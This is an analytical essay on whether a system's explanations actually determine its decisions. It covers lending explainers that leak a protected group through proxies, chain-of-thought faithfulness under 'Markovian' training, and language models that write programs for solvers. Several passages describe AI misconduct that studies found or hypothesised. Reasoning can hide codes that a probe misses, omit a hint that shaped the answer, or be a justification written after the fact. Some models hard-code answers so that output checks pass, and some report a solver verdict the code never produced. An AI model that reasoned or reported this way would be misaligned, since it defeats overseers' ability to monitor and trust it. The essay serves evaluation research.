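On a natural reading of the commentary, these letters fall short, because the duty covers the factors the creditor considered, and the explainer considered the applicant's group. The lender might cite a passage on combining a scoring system with human review, which says the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. But applicants don't pass or fail the explainer, which decides what the answerer will see. In any case, a refused applicant who reads "your credit history is short" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

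An explanation can expose discrimination when it names the protected attribute. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hiring system whose explanation marks the word "Woman" in the name of a chess club on a résumé. This reveals a possible bias without requiring data on applicants' sex. But an explanation that omits the attribute doesn't show that the system ignores it. The invented lender's explanations never mention the group, even though its system relies on it heavily.

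Suppose the lender now deletes the group from the file but leaves the postcode. There are two types of postcode, and each matches one of the groups 90% of the time. The retrained explainer treats postcode type as it used to treat group, citing A for 80% of one type and 20% of the other. The refusal rates become

- group 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
- group 2: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

The reason still carries 0.17 bits of information about the group (1 − h(0.74)). Hiding the group narrows the gap in refusal rates from 60 percentage points to 48.

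### What would certify non-use

Let G be the applicant's group and R the rest of the file. The explainer computes the explanation E = g(G, R, V) and the answerer computes the answer Y = f(E, U), where V and U are random numbers that don't depend on the application. The system does not use the group if changing G while holding R, V and U fixed never changes Y.

Removing the group before the explainer runs is enough to guarantee this. The explanation becomes g(R, V), the decision becomes f(g(R, V), U), and G appears in neither. The proof needs no data and holds however complicated the two stages are. It fails if the remaining inputs still include the group, for example through a title such as "Mrs" or a score that another department computed from the applicant's sex. The proof also covers only the finished system, so the explainer may still have learned to rely on the postcode from past discrimination.

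This proof would work equally well for a system with one stage. Coupling becomes useful when the lender can't remove the attribute at the start, for instance because an applicant's letter refers to it throughout. It is then enough to prove that the explanation doesn't respond to it:

g(1, R, V) = g(2, R, V), for every R and V.

Nobody has to examine the answerer, because the same explanation and the same random numbers always produce the same decision.

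An auditor could also test for one kind of statistical independence, I(G; E | R) = 0, which means that among applicants whose files match in everything else (R), each reason (E) is given at the same rate in every group (G). This is close to non-use, but it doesn't cover combinations of group and file that never occur. If postcode revealed the group perfectly, no two applicants would match on everything else and differ in group, so the condition would hold even for an explainer that read the group directly.

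The other kind is I(G; E) = 0, which means that each reason is equally common in the two groups as a whole. The decision then carries no information about the group, so the refusal rates are equal, but the system can still use the group to decide. Suppose half of group 1 earn less than $30,000 and half of group 2 earn less than $40,000, and the explainer cites "low income" for everyone below the figure for their own group. Half of each group gets this reason, so it carries no information about the group. But the system approves a group 1 applicant who earns $35,000 and refuses a group 2 applicant who earns the same.

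### Non-interference in computer security

Computer scientists had a precise definition of not using information long before lenders had neural networks. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. SRI, the research institute where they worked, says the idea provided a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

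Their definition compares two runs of a machine. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let P(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from the first group. Then non-interference means

outᵤ(w) = outᵤ(P(w)), for every sequence w and every user u in the second group,

where outᵤ is what user u sees at the end.

Suppose one clerk at a lender enters the applicant's group, another enters the rest of the file, and a loan officer sees the reason and the decision. The group is noninterfering if deleting the first clerk's entries never changes what the officer sees for any possible file, however rare. The definition applies to deterministic machines, so a system that draws random numbers has to treat them as another input.

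The coupling guarantee resembles a different kind of security policy, which lets processes communicate only through specified channels. Goguen and Meseguer mention earlier work on systems with this kind of policy. In a coupled system, the explanation is the permitted channel between the credit application and the decision. The policy doesn't restrict what information passes through that channel.

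They also describe four stages in making a system secure: finding out what a community needs, stating it as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical, and somebody must still check that the program matches the model. For a lender, the earlier stages include deciding whether the requirement covers only the applicant's group or also their postcode.

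Non-interference does not settle that choice. Goguen and Meseguer expressly exclude breaches in which somebody uses logic or statistics to infer unauthorised information from information they are allowed to have, such as inferring the group from a postcode. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* draws a related distinction between information flow and information sharing. In the postcode system, the group and the decision share 0.17 bits of information even though none flows from the group field to the decision.

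### Proxies and equal outcomes

The invented systems show that non-use of the attribute and equal outcomes can come apart in both directions.

| System | Refusal rates, group 1 and group 2 | Information about the group | Can changing only the group change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer reads the group | 80% and 20% | 0.28 bits | Yes |
| Explainer reads the postcode instead | 74% and 26% | 0.17 bits | No |
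| Each group has its own income limit | 50% and 50% | 0 bits | Yes |

The lender with separate income limits refuses applicants from each group at the same rate, but Regulation B bars this method if the groups are defined by a trait such as sex, because the scoring system would use that trait as a variable.

Not using proxies is harder to define. Almost everything in a credit file, including income, is correlated with some protected characteristic, so banning every correlated fact would leave little to base a decision on. Removing correlated fields one at a time might not work either, because two fields that are each uncorrelated with group membership can reveal it in combination.

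Under a narrower definition, whether a fact is a proxy depends on why it is useful. If postcode helps to predict repayment across all applicants but not within either group, it is useful to the lender only as a stand-in for the group. If it also predicts repayment within each group, the lender has an independent reason to use it, although it may still work partly as a proxy.

Under federal law, liability now depends on the lender's intent. A lender who keeps the postcode because it correlates with membership in the protected group breaks the rule, while one who never noticed the connection may not, even if both run the same program and refuse the same people. No proof about information flow could distinguish the two. Under the old effects test, a case against either lender could have started from the unequal refusal rates.

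### What a failed probe leaves open

An auditor who suspects that the reasons reveal the group could train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from them. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the reasons contain information about the group, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that they don't.

Suppose the probe gives each applicant's true group the probability q(G | E) after reading the reason. Its average loss in bits can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, H(G | E), so

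H(G) − average of [−log₂ q(G | E)] ≤ I(G; E).

The left side is therefore a lower bound on the information in the explanation. For the lender's A and B, a probe that always assigns 80% probability to the likelier group has an average loss of 0.72 bits, so the bound equals the full 0.28 bits. A probe that has learned nothing gives a bound of zero, which holds for every explanation. An auditor can't use a failed probe to certify that the information is absent, because that requires an upper bound.

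A probe can completely miss a simple code. Suppose the explainer writes its own letters and can choose "short" or "brief", and "history" or "record". In group 1 it alternates between "short history" and "brief record", and in group 2 between "short record" and "brief history". Each of the four words appears in half of each group's letters, so a probe that adds up a separate weight for each word, as logistic regression does, will do no better than chance at identifying the group. A probe that uses pairs of words will be right every time, and so could an answerer that had learned the code. With ten such choices, an explainer could make the signal depend on all ten, so that any nine of them reveal nothing about the group.

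Counting is better than probing when the explainer must choose from a fixed list. But even if A appeared for exactly half of the 500 applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 19,000 applicants per group. The list of possible explanations can also be long, since a lender who cites up to four of 20 reasons has 6,195 combinations to choose from.

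Counting results by group requires knowing each applicant's group. Madsen and colleagues note that the law heavily regulates such data in most of the world and that it can be very hard to obtain. Regulation B allows lenders to use some of this information only to test their own practices.

### Paired tests

A paired test compares two applications that differ only in the protected attribute. Investigators have long run such tests with people. Critics of the new rule cited a pilot study of matched pairs in small-business lending, published by the CFPB in 2024, as evidence of discrimination or discouragement. The agency replied that, according to the study, its findings should not be generalised to the wider market or to specific lenders. The comparison is cleaner with software, because a tester can submit the same file twice and change one field, while two human applicants always differ in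 other ways.

To test whether a credit decision uses a protected attribute, the tester has to run the explainer again after changing the applicant's group. If the explanation stays fixed while the group changes, the decision can't change either, so the test only confirms the coupling guarantee that the decision depends only on the explanation. Certificates for a fixed mask have the same limitation.

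The test result also depends on whether the tester can control the explainer's random draws. Suppose the lender's explainer draws a number between 0 and 1, and cites A if the number is below 0.8 for group 1 or below 0.2 for group 2. If the tester keeps the draw fixed, changing the group changes the decision in 60% of files. With fresh draws, the two decisions differ 68% of the time, but two runs on an unchanged file also differ 32% of the time. A tester who can't control the draws has to run each version of the file many times and compare the refusal rates.

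With the random numbers fixed, one changed decision proves that the system used the group. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because non-interference requires that the decision would not change in any possible file. If no decision changes in 1,000 randomly chosen files, the tester can be 95% confident that the decision would change in fewer than about 0.3% of such files. A rule that changed the decision in one file in 10,000 would go undetected about 90% of the time.

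Paired tests on the group also miss proxies. The postcode system passes every such test because its explainer never receives the group. Changing the postcode would show that it affects the decision, but not whether it does so as a sign of the group or of credit risk.

In written applications, it can be unclear what changing only the protected attribute involves. *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) discusses the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing." Changing the gender means changing "he", and presumably "congressman" too. In a longer text, a tester would also have to decide whether to change first names, clubs and career breaks. If the tester changes too little, the text contradicts itself and the system may react to the contradiction. Changing more begins to test proxies as well, so the result no longer isolates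 the attribute.

### Excerpts trained to leave out gender

He and colleagues tried to limit protected information in a system that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The data set has 393,423 biographies, 28 professions and two gender labels. The system has the usual selector and predictor, and the experimenters trained it in two steps:

1. Train a separate selector and predictor to guess the person's gender, and record how strongly this selector wants each word.
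2. Train the profession system, with an added penalty for selecting words that the gender selector wants strongly.

A word's importance to either selector is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the selector picks it. If the word's importance for gender, b, exceeds a threshold τ, the penalty is its importance for the profession plus (b − τ). Words below the threshold are not penalized, so the developer can choose how much gender information to tolerate by setting τ.

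The table compares the result with other systems. The gender score is the F1 for predicting gender from what the system uses. The gap is the difference in how well the system recognises men's and women's true professions, combined across professions.

| System | Profession accuracy | Gender score | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary excerpt | 0.80 | 0.98 | – |
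| Excerpt with the gender penalty | 0.796 | 0.375 | 0.054 |
| Training against a gender classifier | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.057 |
| Repeatedly projecting out gender | 0.752 | – | 0.095 |

The ordinary excerpt reveals gender as well as the full text does, so restricting the predictor to an excerpt gives no protection by itself. The penalty lowered the gender score to 0.375 and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The penalty had to be applied during training, since re-ranking the words by gender importance in a finished system gave an accuracy of only 0.70 and a gender score of 0.45. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the penalty lowered the gender score from 0.56 to 0.37 and left the toxicity score at 0.73.

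The gender score does not prove that the system ignored gender. If men and women are about equally common, a coin flip would score roughly 0.5, so 0.375 is worse than chance. This suggests that the gender classifier was giving nearly everyone the same label. Another classifier might still be able to infer gender from the excerpts, which contained about 65% of the text. The selector also read the full text, so gender could have influenced which words it chose, as "Iran" did in the film review.

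The smaller gap is better evidence because it is measured from the whole system's answers and doesn't depend on a probe. It shows that the system performs more equally for men and women, but it doesn't prove that the system doesn't use the protected attribute.

He and colleagues argue that a fair system should ignore sensitive information when it is unnecessary and otherwise use as little as the task requires, so they were not trying to eliminate its use. Removing every gendered word from the sentence about the congressman would leave only the singing, and the system might answer "singer". Elsewhere they would replace "professor", which often predicts gender in their data, with words such as "NYU" and "teaches". This policy is reasonable for classifying biographies, but a lender could not use it to justify including sex in a scoring system, even if doing so made the predictions more accurate.

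*InterFair* (2022) finds that a model trained to avoid bias can still select biased excerpts, and therefore lets users correct the selection in ordinary language. Less biased excerpts might not lead to fairer decisions, however. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) cites earlier findings that reducing bias inside a model may not make its performance fairer.

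## Language models that answer from their reasoning text alone

If a lender asks a language model to reason in writing about an applicant, the system is still not coupled. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model can still read the applicant's whole file when it decides, and it may ignore what it has written.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when models learn to do this. They trained small networks on short chains of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96:

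2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the question, the second is the reasoning, and the last number is the answer. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the second expression, so changing 18 to 20 changes the answer to 1. In skip-step reasoning, the network computes the answer from the first expression alone.

Wang and colleagues put random numbers into some of the questions and middle steps, because real training data also contains mistakes. The networks learned stepwise reasoning when mistakes in the middle steps were rare, but learned to skip the middle step when mistakes exceeded a certain rate. Longer training could have the same effect. With random numbers in 1% of the questions and 10% of the middle steps, a network first relied on the step, then its answers became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally it ignored the step. These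 networks had only three layers, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large language models. The same incentive probably does apply, because a model that sees both the question and the reasoning can reduce its errors by relying on whichever is more accurate.

### Hiding the question

The Markovian training of Viteri and colleagues takes the question away before the model answers:

1. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed number of tokens.
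2. The training program deletes the question.
3. The same model reads the reasoning alone and gives a probability to each possible answer.

In symbols, the process factorises as

p(reasoning, answer | question) = u(reasoning | question) × π(answer | reasoning),

where u is the model as explainer and π is the model as answerer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

R = ln π(correct answer | reasoning) − ln π′(correct answer | reasoning′).

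The primes refer to a frozen copy of the original model and the reasoning that this copy writes for the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 20%, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model writes several versions of its reasoning for each question, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely.

Training also adjusts the model directly to make the correct answer more likely given the text. The explainer and the answerer therefore learn together, the same arrangement that produced a private code in the digit classifier. When Viteri and colleagues left out this step, average accuracy over five tests fell only from 66.6% to 62.0%, so most of the performance does not depend on it.

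The length limits range from 50 to 150 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a code. The main obstacle to one is a penalty for departing from ordinary text:

0.1 × D(u ‖ u′)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over texts has moved from the original model's. The penalty is large for gibberish but small for minor choices of wording. Suppose the original model would write "big" or "large" equally often, and the trained model always writes "large" when the answer is yes and "big" when it is no. The divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the penalty is at most 0.07. This is small compared with the rewards, which training rescales to a standard deviation of 1. The penalty may be even smaller for a sensible-looking argument for an answer the model has already chosen, because the original model would readily write such arguments too.

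### Accuracy without the question

Viteri and colleagues compared their method with the same training but with the question left visible. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024.

| Test | Before training | Trained with the question visible | Trained with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
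| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 percentage points on average. Most of the drop comes from MMLU, and the differences on the last three tests are within the margin of error. MMLU questions can be long and come with several options, so 150 tokens may not hold everything the answerer needs.

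The low scores before Markovian training make the gains look larger than they are. On MMLU, random guessing among four options scores 25%, more than the model's 21.4% before training. Kurtulush (2026) tested the same model with ordinary prompts in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. It scored 68.8% on MMLU with no written reasoning, and 73.6% on GSM8K when it could write up to 2,048 tokens. Much of the improvement from Markovian training probably comes from the model learning to use abilities it already had to write a short text that makes sense without the question.

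Before training, the model answered the sums by listing the numbers and giving a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote out each addition, as in "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83", so anyone can check each line. With the same training, Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the sums.

In another task, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens, and then predicted the article's next 100 tokens from those 50 alone. For an article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, the trained model mostly wrote a shortened version of the opening. This summary is useful for predicting what comes next but contains no reasoning. Training rewarded any text that made the correct continuation likely, which a summary can do as well as an argument can.

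### Damaging the text

To find out how much the answers depend on the reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning text in five ways: deleting random tokens, replacing random characters, changing digits, cutting off the beginning, or cutting off the end. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost from this damage when it could not see the question than when it could, averaged over all five kinds.

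| Test | Average | Beginning cut off | End cut off | Digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | 43.9 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| SVAMP | 11.2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 4.4 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | −1.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −4.3 |

The design would lead us to expect a positive average, because a model that can't see the question has only its reasoning text to work with. The sums are the exception because both models needed their written steps. Replacing a fifth of the characters in those steps made each model lose about half of its correct answers.

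On ARC-Challenge, losing the beginning of the reasoning text hurt far more than losing the end. The model may have stated its answer first and justified it afterwards, or it may have put the most useful facts first.

These tests don't show whether the answerer follows the steps or copies the conclusion. In the published examples, the text for one sum states "The answer is 761" after the final addition, and the text for a word problem about frogs ends with the statement that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest. A better test would change one intermediate sum and leave the stated answer unchanged. If the answerer still gave 761, it would have ignored the calculation.

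The explainer may still have needed each subtotal in the calculation to find the next. But the coupling guarantee doesn't cover the writing of the explanation, because the explainer can see the question throughout. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might wrongly calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A coupled model could do the same, and its answerer would read only the corrected value at the end.

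### Giving the text to other models

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama's training went on, its reasoning made the correct answer more likely for all three models, as well as for Llama. In a separate experiment, texts that Mistral had learned to write about Wikipedia articles also helped Llama.

This is good evidence against a purely private code. The other models took no part in the training, so they had no chance to learn one, as with the separate evaluator for the digit classifier. GPT-2 is also much smaller than Llama and unlikely to decipher anything subtle. A code could still exist alongside the plain text and help only Llama. A tester could check for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and seeing whether Llama's accuracy falls more than that of the other models.

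Transfer is much weaker evidence that the reasoning led to the answer. GPT-2 can find "108" in the last sentence without following the argument about the frogs, so a text containing only "The answer is 108" might have transferred best. Llama's text would have helped GPT-2 just as much if Llama had guessed 108 first and then written a calculation to fit.

A more informative test would stop the text before it reveals the answer and let the other model finish the problem. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how likely a model is to succeed when it continues from partial reasoning, and reports that models can benefit from the insights of stronger ones. If partial text helps without giving away the answer, its steps must be useful. Even then, the first model may have known the answer before it wrote them.

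### Can the model know the answer before it writes?

Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't work out the answers to hard questions without writing down intermediate steps. Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and passes each token up through 32 layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this point about transformers in general.

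There is no proof that this limit applies to everyday questions. Kurtulush calculated that, for the models in the study, a theorem about the limits of transformers applies only to prompts of more than about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The argument therefore has to be tested by experiment. Kurtulush gave Llama 800 questions from each of three tests and asked for answers with and without written reasoning. Accuracy is in per cent.

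| Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 73.6 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2 | 85.5 |

The GSM8K results support the argument, since the model can rarely solve these problems without writing. On the other two tests, it usually has the right answer before it writes anything, so its reasoning could easily be a justification for that answer. Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen these questions during training. That possibility doesn't help the argument, because a memorised answer is also available before the model starts writing.

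The argument also applies to fewer questions as models improve. Without written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 solved 23.1% of the GSM8K problems, and the 32-billion-parameter version solved 39.9%. Even when a stronger model needs to write, it may be able to do more of its reasoning between the results it writes down. The text would then be necessary for reaching the answer but leave out most of the reasoning.

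Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Filler can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps, but it gives the network more room for parallel calculations. A model trained with the question hidden could use harmless padding in the same way and then state the result in its last line.

Viteri and colleagues accept that their model could, in principle, work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to match. They consider this unlikely in practice because of the penalty and the length limit, but they "do not claim full faithfulness". They aim for informativeness, which means that the text alone is enough to predict the answer, and this describes their results reasonably well. Their view that the model is unlikely to work out the answer first seems too optimistic for MMLU and ARC-Challenge,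 where it can usually find the answer without writing anything.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought is not enough to explain a model without further checks. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that relied on the text reflecting the model's computation. Their criteria for a faithful explanation help to identify what hiding the question does and doesn't achieve.

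| Criterion | Meaning | Does hiding the question ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the reasoning | Only in that the answerer has no other source of information about the question |
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | No |
| Completeness | The text mentions every important cause | No |
| Soundness | The steps are logically correct or meet another suitable standard | No |

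They apply soundness less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning faithfully.

In one of their examples, the model must find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It correctly calculates a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may copy 32 into its calculation without mentioning the hint. Hiding the question from the answerer would not help, because the answerer would read that the sum is 32 and answer 32, and the text would still not show where the number came from.

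Much of the evidence against chain-of-thought comes from hints like this. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was never the one the model had originally given. They then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Let x and c be the original question and reasoning, let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

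direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The professor's opinion had an indirect effect reliably different from zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning can be incomplete and still help determine the answer.

Coupling removes the direct effect, so the professor could influence the answer only through the text. The reply is then right that the text affects the answer. But the criticism about completeness remains, because a reader who sees only arguments about the subject doesn't know that the professor's opinion produced them. This is the unexplained explainer again. A large indirect effect wouldn't show that those arguments influenced the answer either. If the reasoning written after the hint ended by naming the professor's answer,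 the effect would be large even if the arguments before it made no difference.

Running the explainer several times might expose some of these influences. With 16 attempts per question, one of the models that Zaman and Srivastava tested mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. When they put the hint in metadata or marked the suggested answer with black squares, extra attempts hardly helped the smaller models. An overseer could therefore learn about some influences by repetition but shouldn't treat silence as evidence that there were none. (The automatic judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable, and caught only 31% of the mentions that people found.)

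### Driving decisions as a chain of reasons

Research on self-driving cars has produced a stricter definition. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that look at camera images, describe the scene, justify a move, name a manoeuvre and then plan a path. They define a faithful model as one in which each stage depends only on the stage before it:

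p(description | images) × p(justification | description) × p(manoeuvre | justification) × p(path | manoeuvre)

Markovian training lets the answer depend on any part of the text, whereas here the path can depend only on the manoeuvre. In causal terms, the definition requires that if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car plans a right turn and the images cannot restore the original path by another route. A justification could then not rely on a cyclist whom the description left out. The chain would still not explain the first stage, where the model describes some parts of the scene and omits others.

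Foutter and colleagues' driving model still has access to the images when it plans the path, so it doesn't have this structure. A strict version would struggle, because "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether five pairs of stages were consistent with each other, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. They prove that a faithful chain would always pass perfect checks of this kind. But a chain that passes isn't necessarily faithful, because a model could plan its path directly from the images and write consistent reasoning alongside it.

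On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 instead of 4.17. Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three.

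In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. Hiding the images from the last stage would force the path to depend on the words, but it would prevent this contradiction only if the last stage also learned to read "slow down" in its ordinary sense.

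## Language models that write a program for a solver to run

A language model that answers from a written explanation may not read the words in their ordinary sense. This problem disappears if the explanation is a computer program, because the software that runs it follows the programming language's public rules and doesn't learn private meanings for its symbols. Some systems therefore use a language model only to translate the question into a program, which a solver then runs to get the answer. The solver may be a Python interpreter or a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints.

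### Pipelines from 2023 to 2026

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues built an early version in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their language model breaks a question into smaller ones, which it writes as comments, and adds code to answer each. A solver then runs the code.

Coupling usually lowers accuracy, but here it raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the pipeline solved 72.3% of them, compared with 63.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought. When Codex had to work out the result of its own program without the solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points. On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the pipeline scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for chain-of-thought, partly because Codex made syntax errors in Datalog, a less common programming language.

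In *LOGIC-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to logic puzzles, with a different solver for each of four kinds of problem. They describe the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the solver returns an error message, the language model uses it to revise the program. This repairs programs that crash, but not programs that run and misstate the puzzle, because those produce no error message.

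*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that turns the text into a network of entities, rules and constraints, then picks a suitable solver for each question. The system averaged 78.7% on five tests of logical reasoning, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain-of-thought, though Logic-LM did better on two of the five. Before the solver runs, a language model removes the rules it classifies as irrelevant. The result is a proof only from the rules that remain after the translation and this removal, though Fan and colleagues call it a rigorous formal proof.

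The choice of language also affects how reliable the answers are. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compares programs written by GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Programs in plain Python, where the model has to design the search itself, were the most likely to return answers that looked right but failed a check. The paper recommends that models mainly state the variables, constraints and goals, and leave the search to the solver.

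### What makes the guarantee stronger

A solver's rules are the published definition of a programming language, so people can read them. When a neural network produces the answer instead, people can test the network but can't read its rules. A deterministic solver also draws no random numbers. Anyone who has the program can rerun it, change a number and run it again, or work through it by hand.

The language model and the solver also can't share a code like the digit classifier's. Python ignores comments, and renaming every variable doesn't change the result, so comments and variable names can't pass the answer to the solver. The program can still contain the answer, but only written out in it or computed by it, where a reader could in principle find it.

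The guarantee covers the code but not the comments. Lyu and colleagues wrote the comments partly for users who can't program, but nothing in their main experiments forces the comments to match the code. The guarantee also holds only if the solver actually runs. In tests of legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models sometimes reported a verdict such as "contradiction" as if it came from the solver, when running their code gave "neutral".

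### One word problem and three programs

In one problem from Lyu and colleagues, two people put shingles on a house. Rob takes 2 hours, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. How many minutes does Royce take? The first program below follows their system's translation, and the other two are invented.

| Translation | Program | Answer | Answer if Rob takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
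| Correct | rob = 2 × 60; royce = rob × 2 + 40 | 280 | 400 |
| Wrong, but runs | rob = 2 × 60; royce = (rob + 40) × 2 | 320 | 440 |
| Hard-coded | royce = 280 | 280 | 280 |

The solver runs all three programs correctly. This guarantees that each number is what its program computes, but not that the program fits the question. The second program adds the 40 minutes before doubling, a mistake that a careful reader can find by comparing the program with the question.

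In the third program, the model worked out the answer beforehand and wrote it into the code. The answer is right, but the program doesn't show how the model got it. Ordinary chain-of-thought gave the wrong answer, 120, on the same problem. If the model had hard-coded that number, the solver would have returned it just as reliably. Changing Rob's time reveals that the third program's answer is hard-coded, because it stays at 280.

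A program can also contain false claims from the model's memory. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the reasoning behind correct answers. The workers judged it entirely correct more than 90% of the time for word problems, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. In one case, the system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

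### Answers the model already had

Reasoning models write a long text before they write their program, and often solve the problem in that text. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 such texts and programs from three openly available models. The tasks involved planning meetings, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. In 77% of cases, the text already contained a complete answer.

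Another language model then judged how each program used that answer. Its labels agreed with a person's in 38 of 40 cases, although the person had seen the judge's evidence. The table covers the 1,791 programs that ran.

| Kind of program | Number | Correct when the model's earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded: prints the earlier answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed: computes an answer, with some decisions already made | 88 | 1 of 13 |
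| Steered: searches in a way that leads to the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent: searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Hard-coding was rare, and 40 of the 47 cases came from one model on one task. The usual evaluation checks only the output, so it would not have revealed the hard-coding. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed.

Even among the independent programs, 37 of the 84 written after a wrong answer printed that same wrong answer. The model may have misread the question once and used that reading in both the answer and the program, or the judge may have missed a subtler influence.

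Telling the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers behind symbols worked much better. In the shingling problem, the model would read that Rob takes T1 and that Royce takes D1 more than double that. It would write "royce = T1 × 2 + D1", and the solver would receive the actual times only when it ran the program. On two scheduling tasks, hiding the numbers removed 97% of the text in which models solved the problem themselves, without lowering accuracy.

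For the hidden values, the guarantee covers the whole system. The model never receives them, so changing one can't change the program, and they affect the answer only through rules that anyone can read. This is a stronger guarantee than a fixed mask or a fixed excerpt provides. However, the model could still write (T1 + D1) × 2. The method also works only for problems whose values can be cleanly separated from their structure.

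### How often translations are wrong

Researchers usually report how many programs run and, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) does, how many of those give the right answer. Neither figure shows whether a program matches its question, since the program with the hard-coded 280 passes both tests. Programs that fail to run are less dangerous because everyone can see the failure. In the legal tests of *Know Your Limits*, even the best model, Claude, made this kind of error in about 25.5% of cases.

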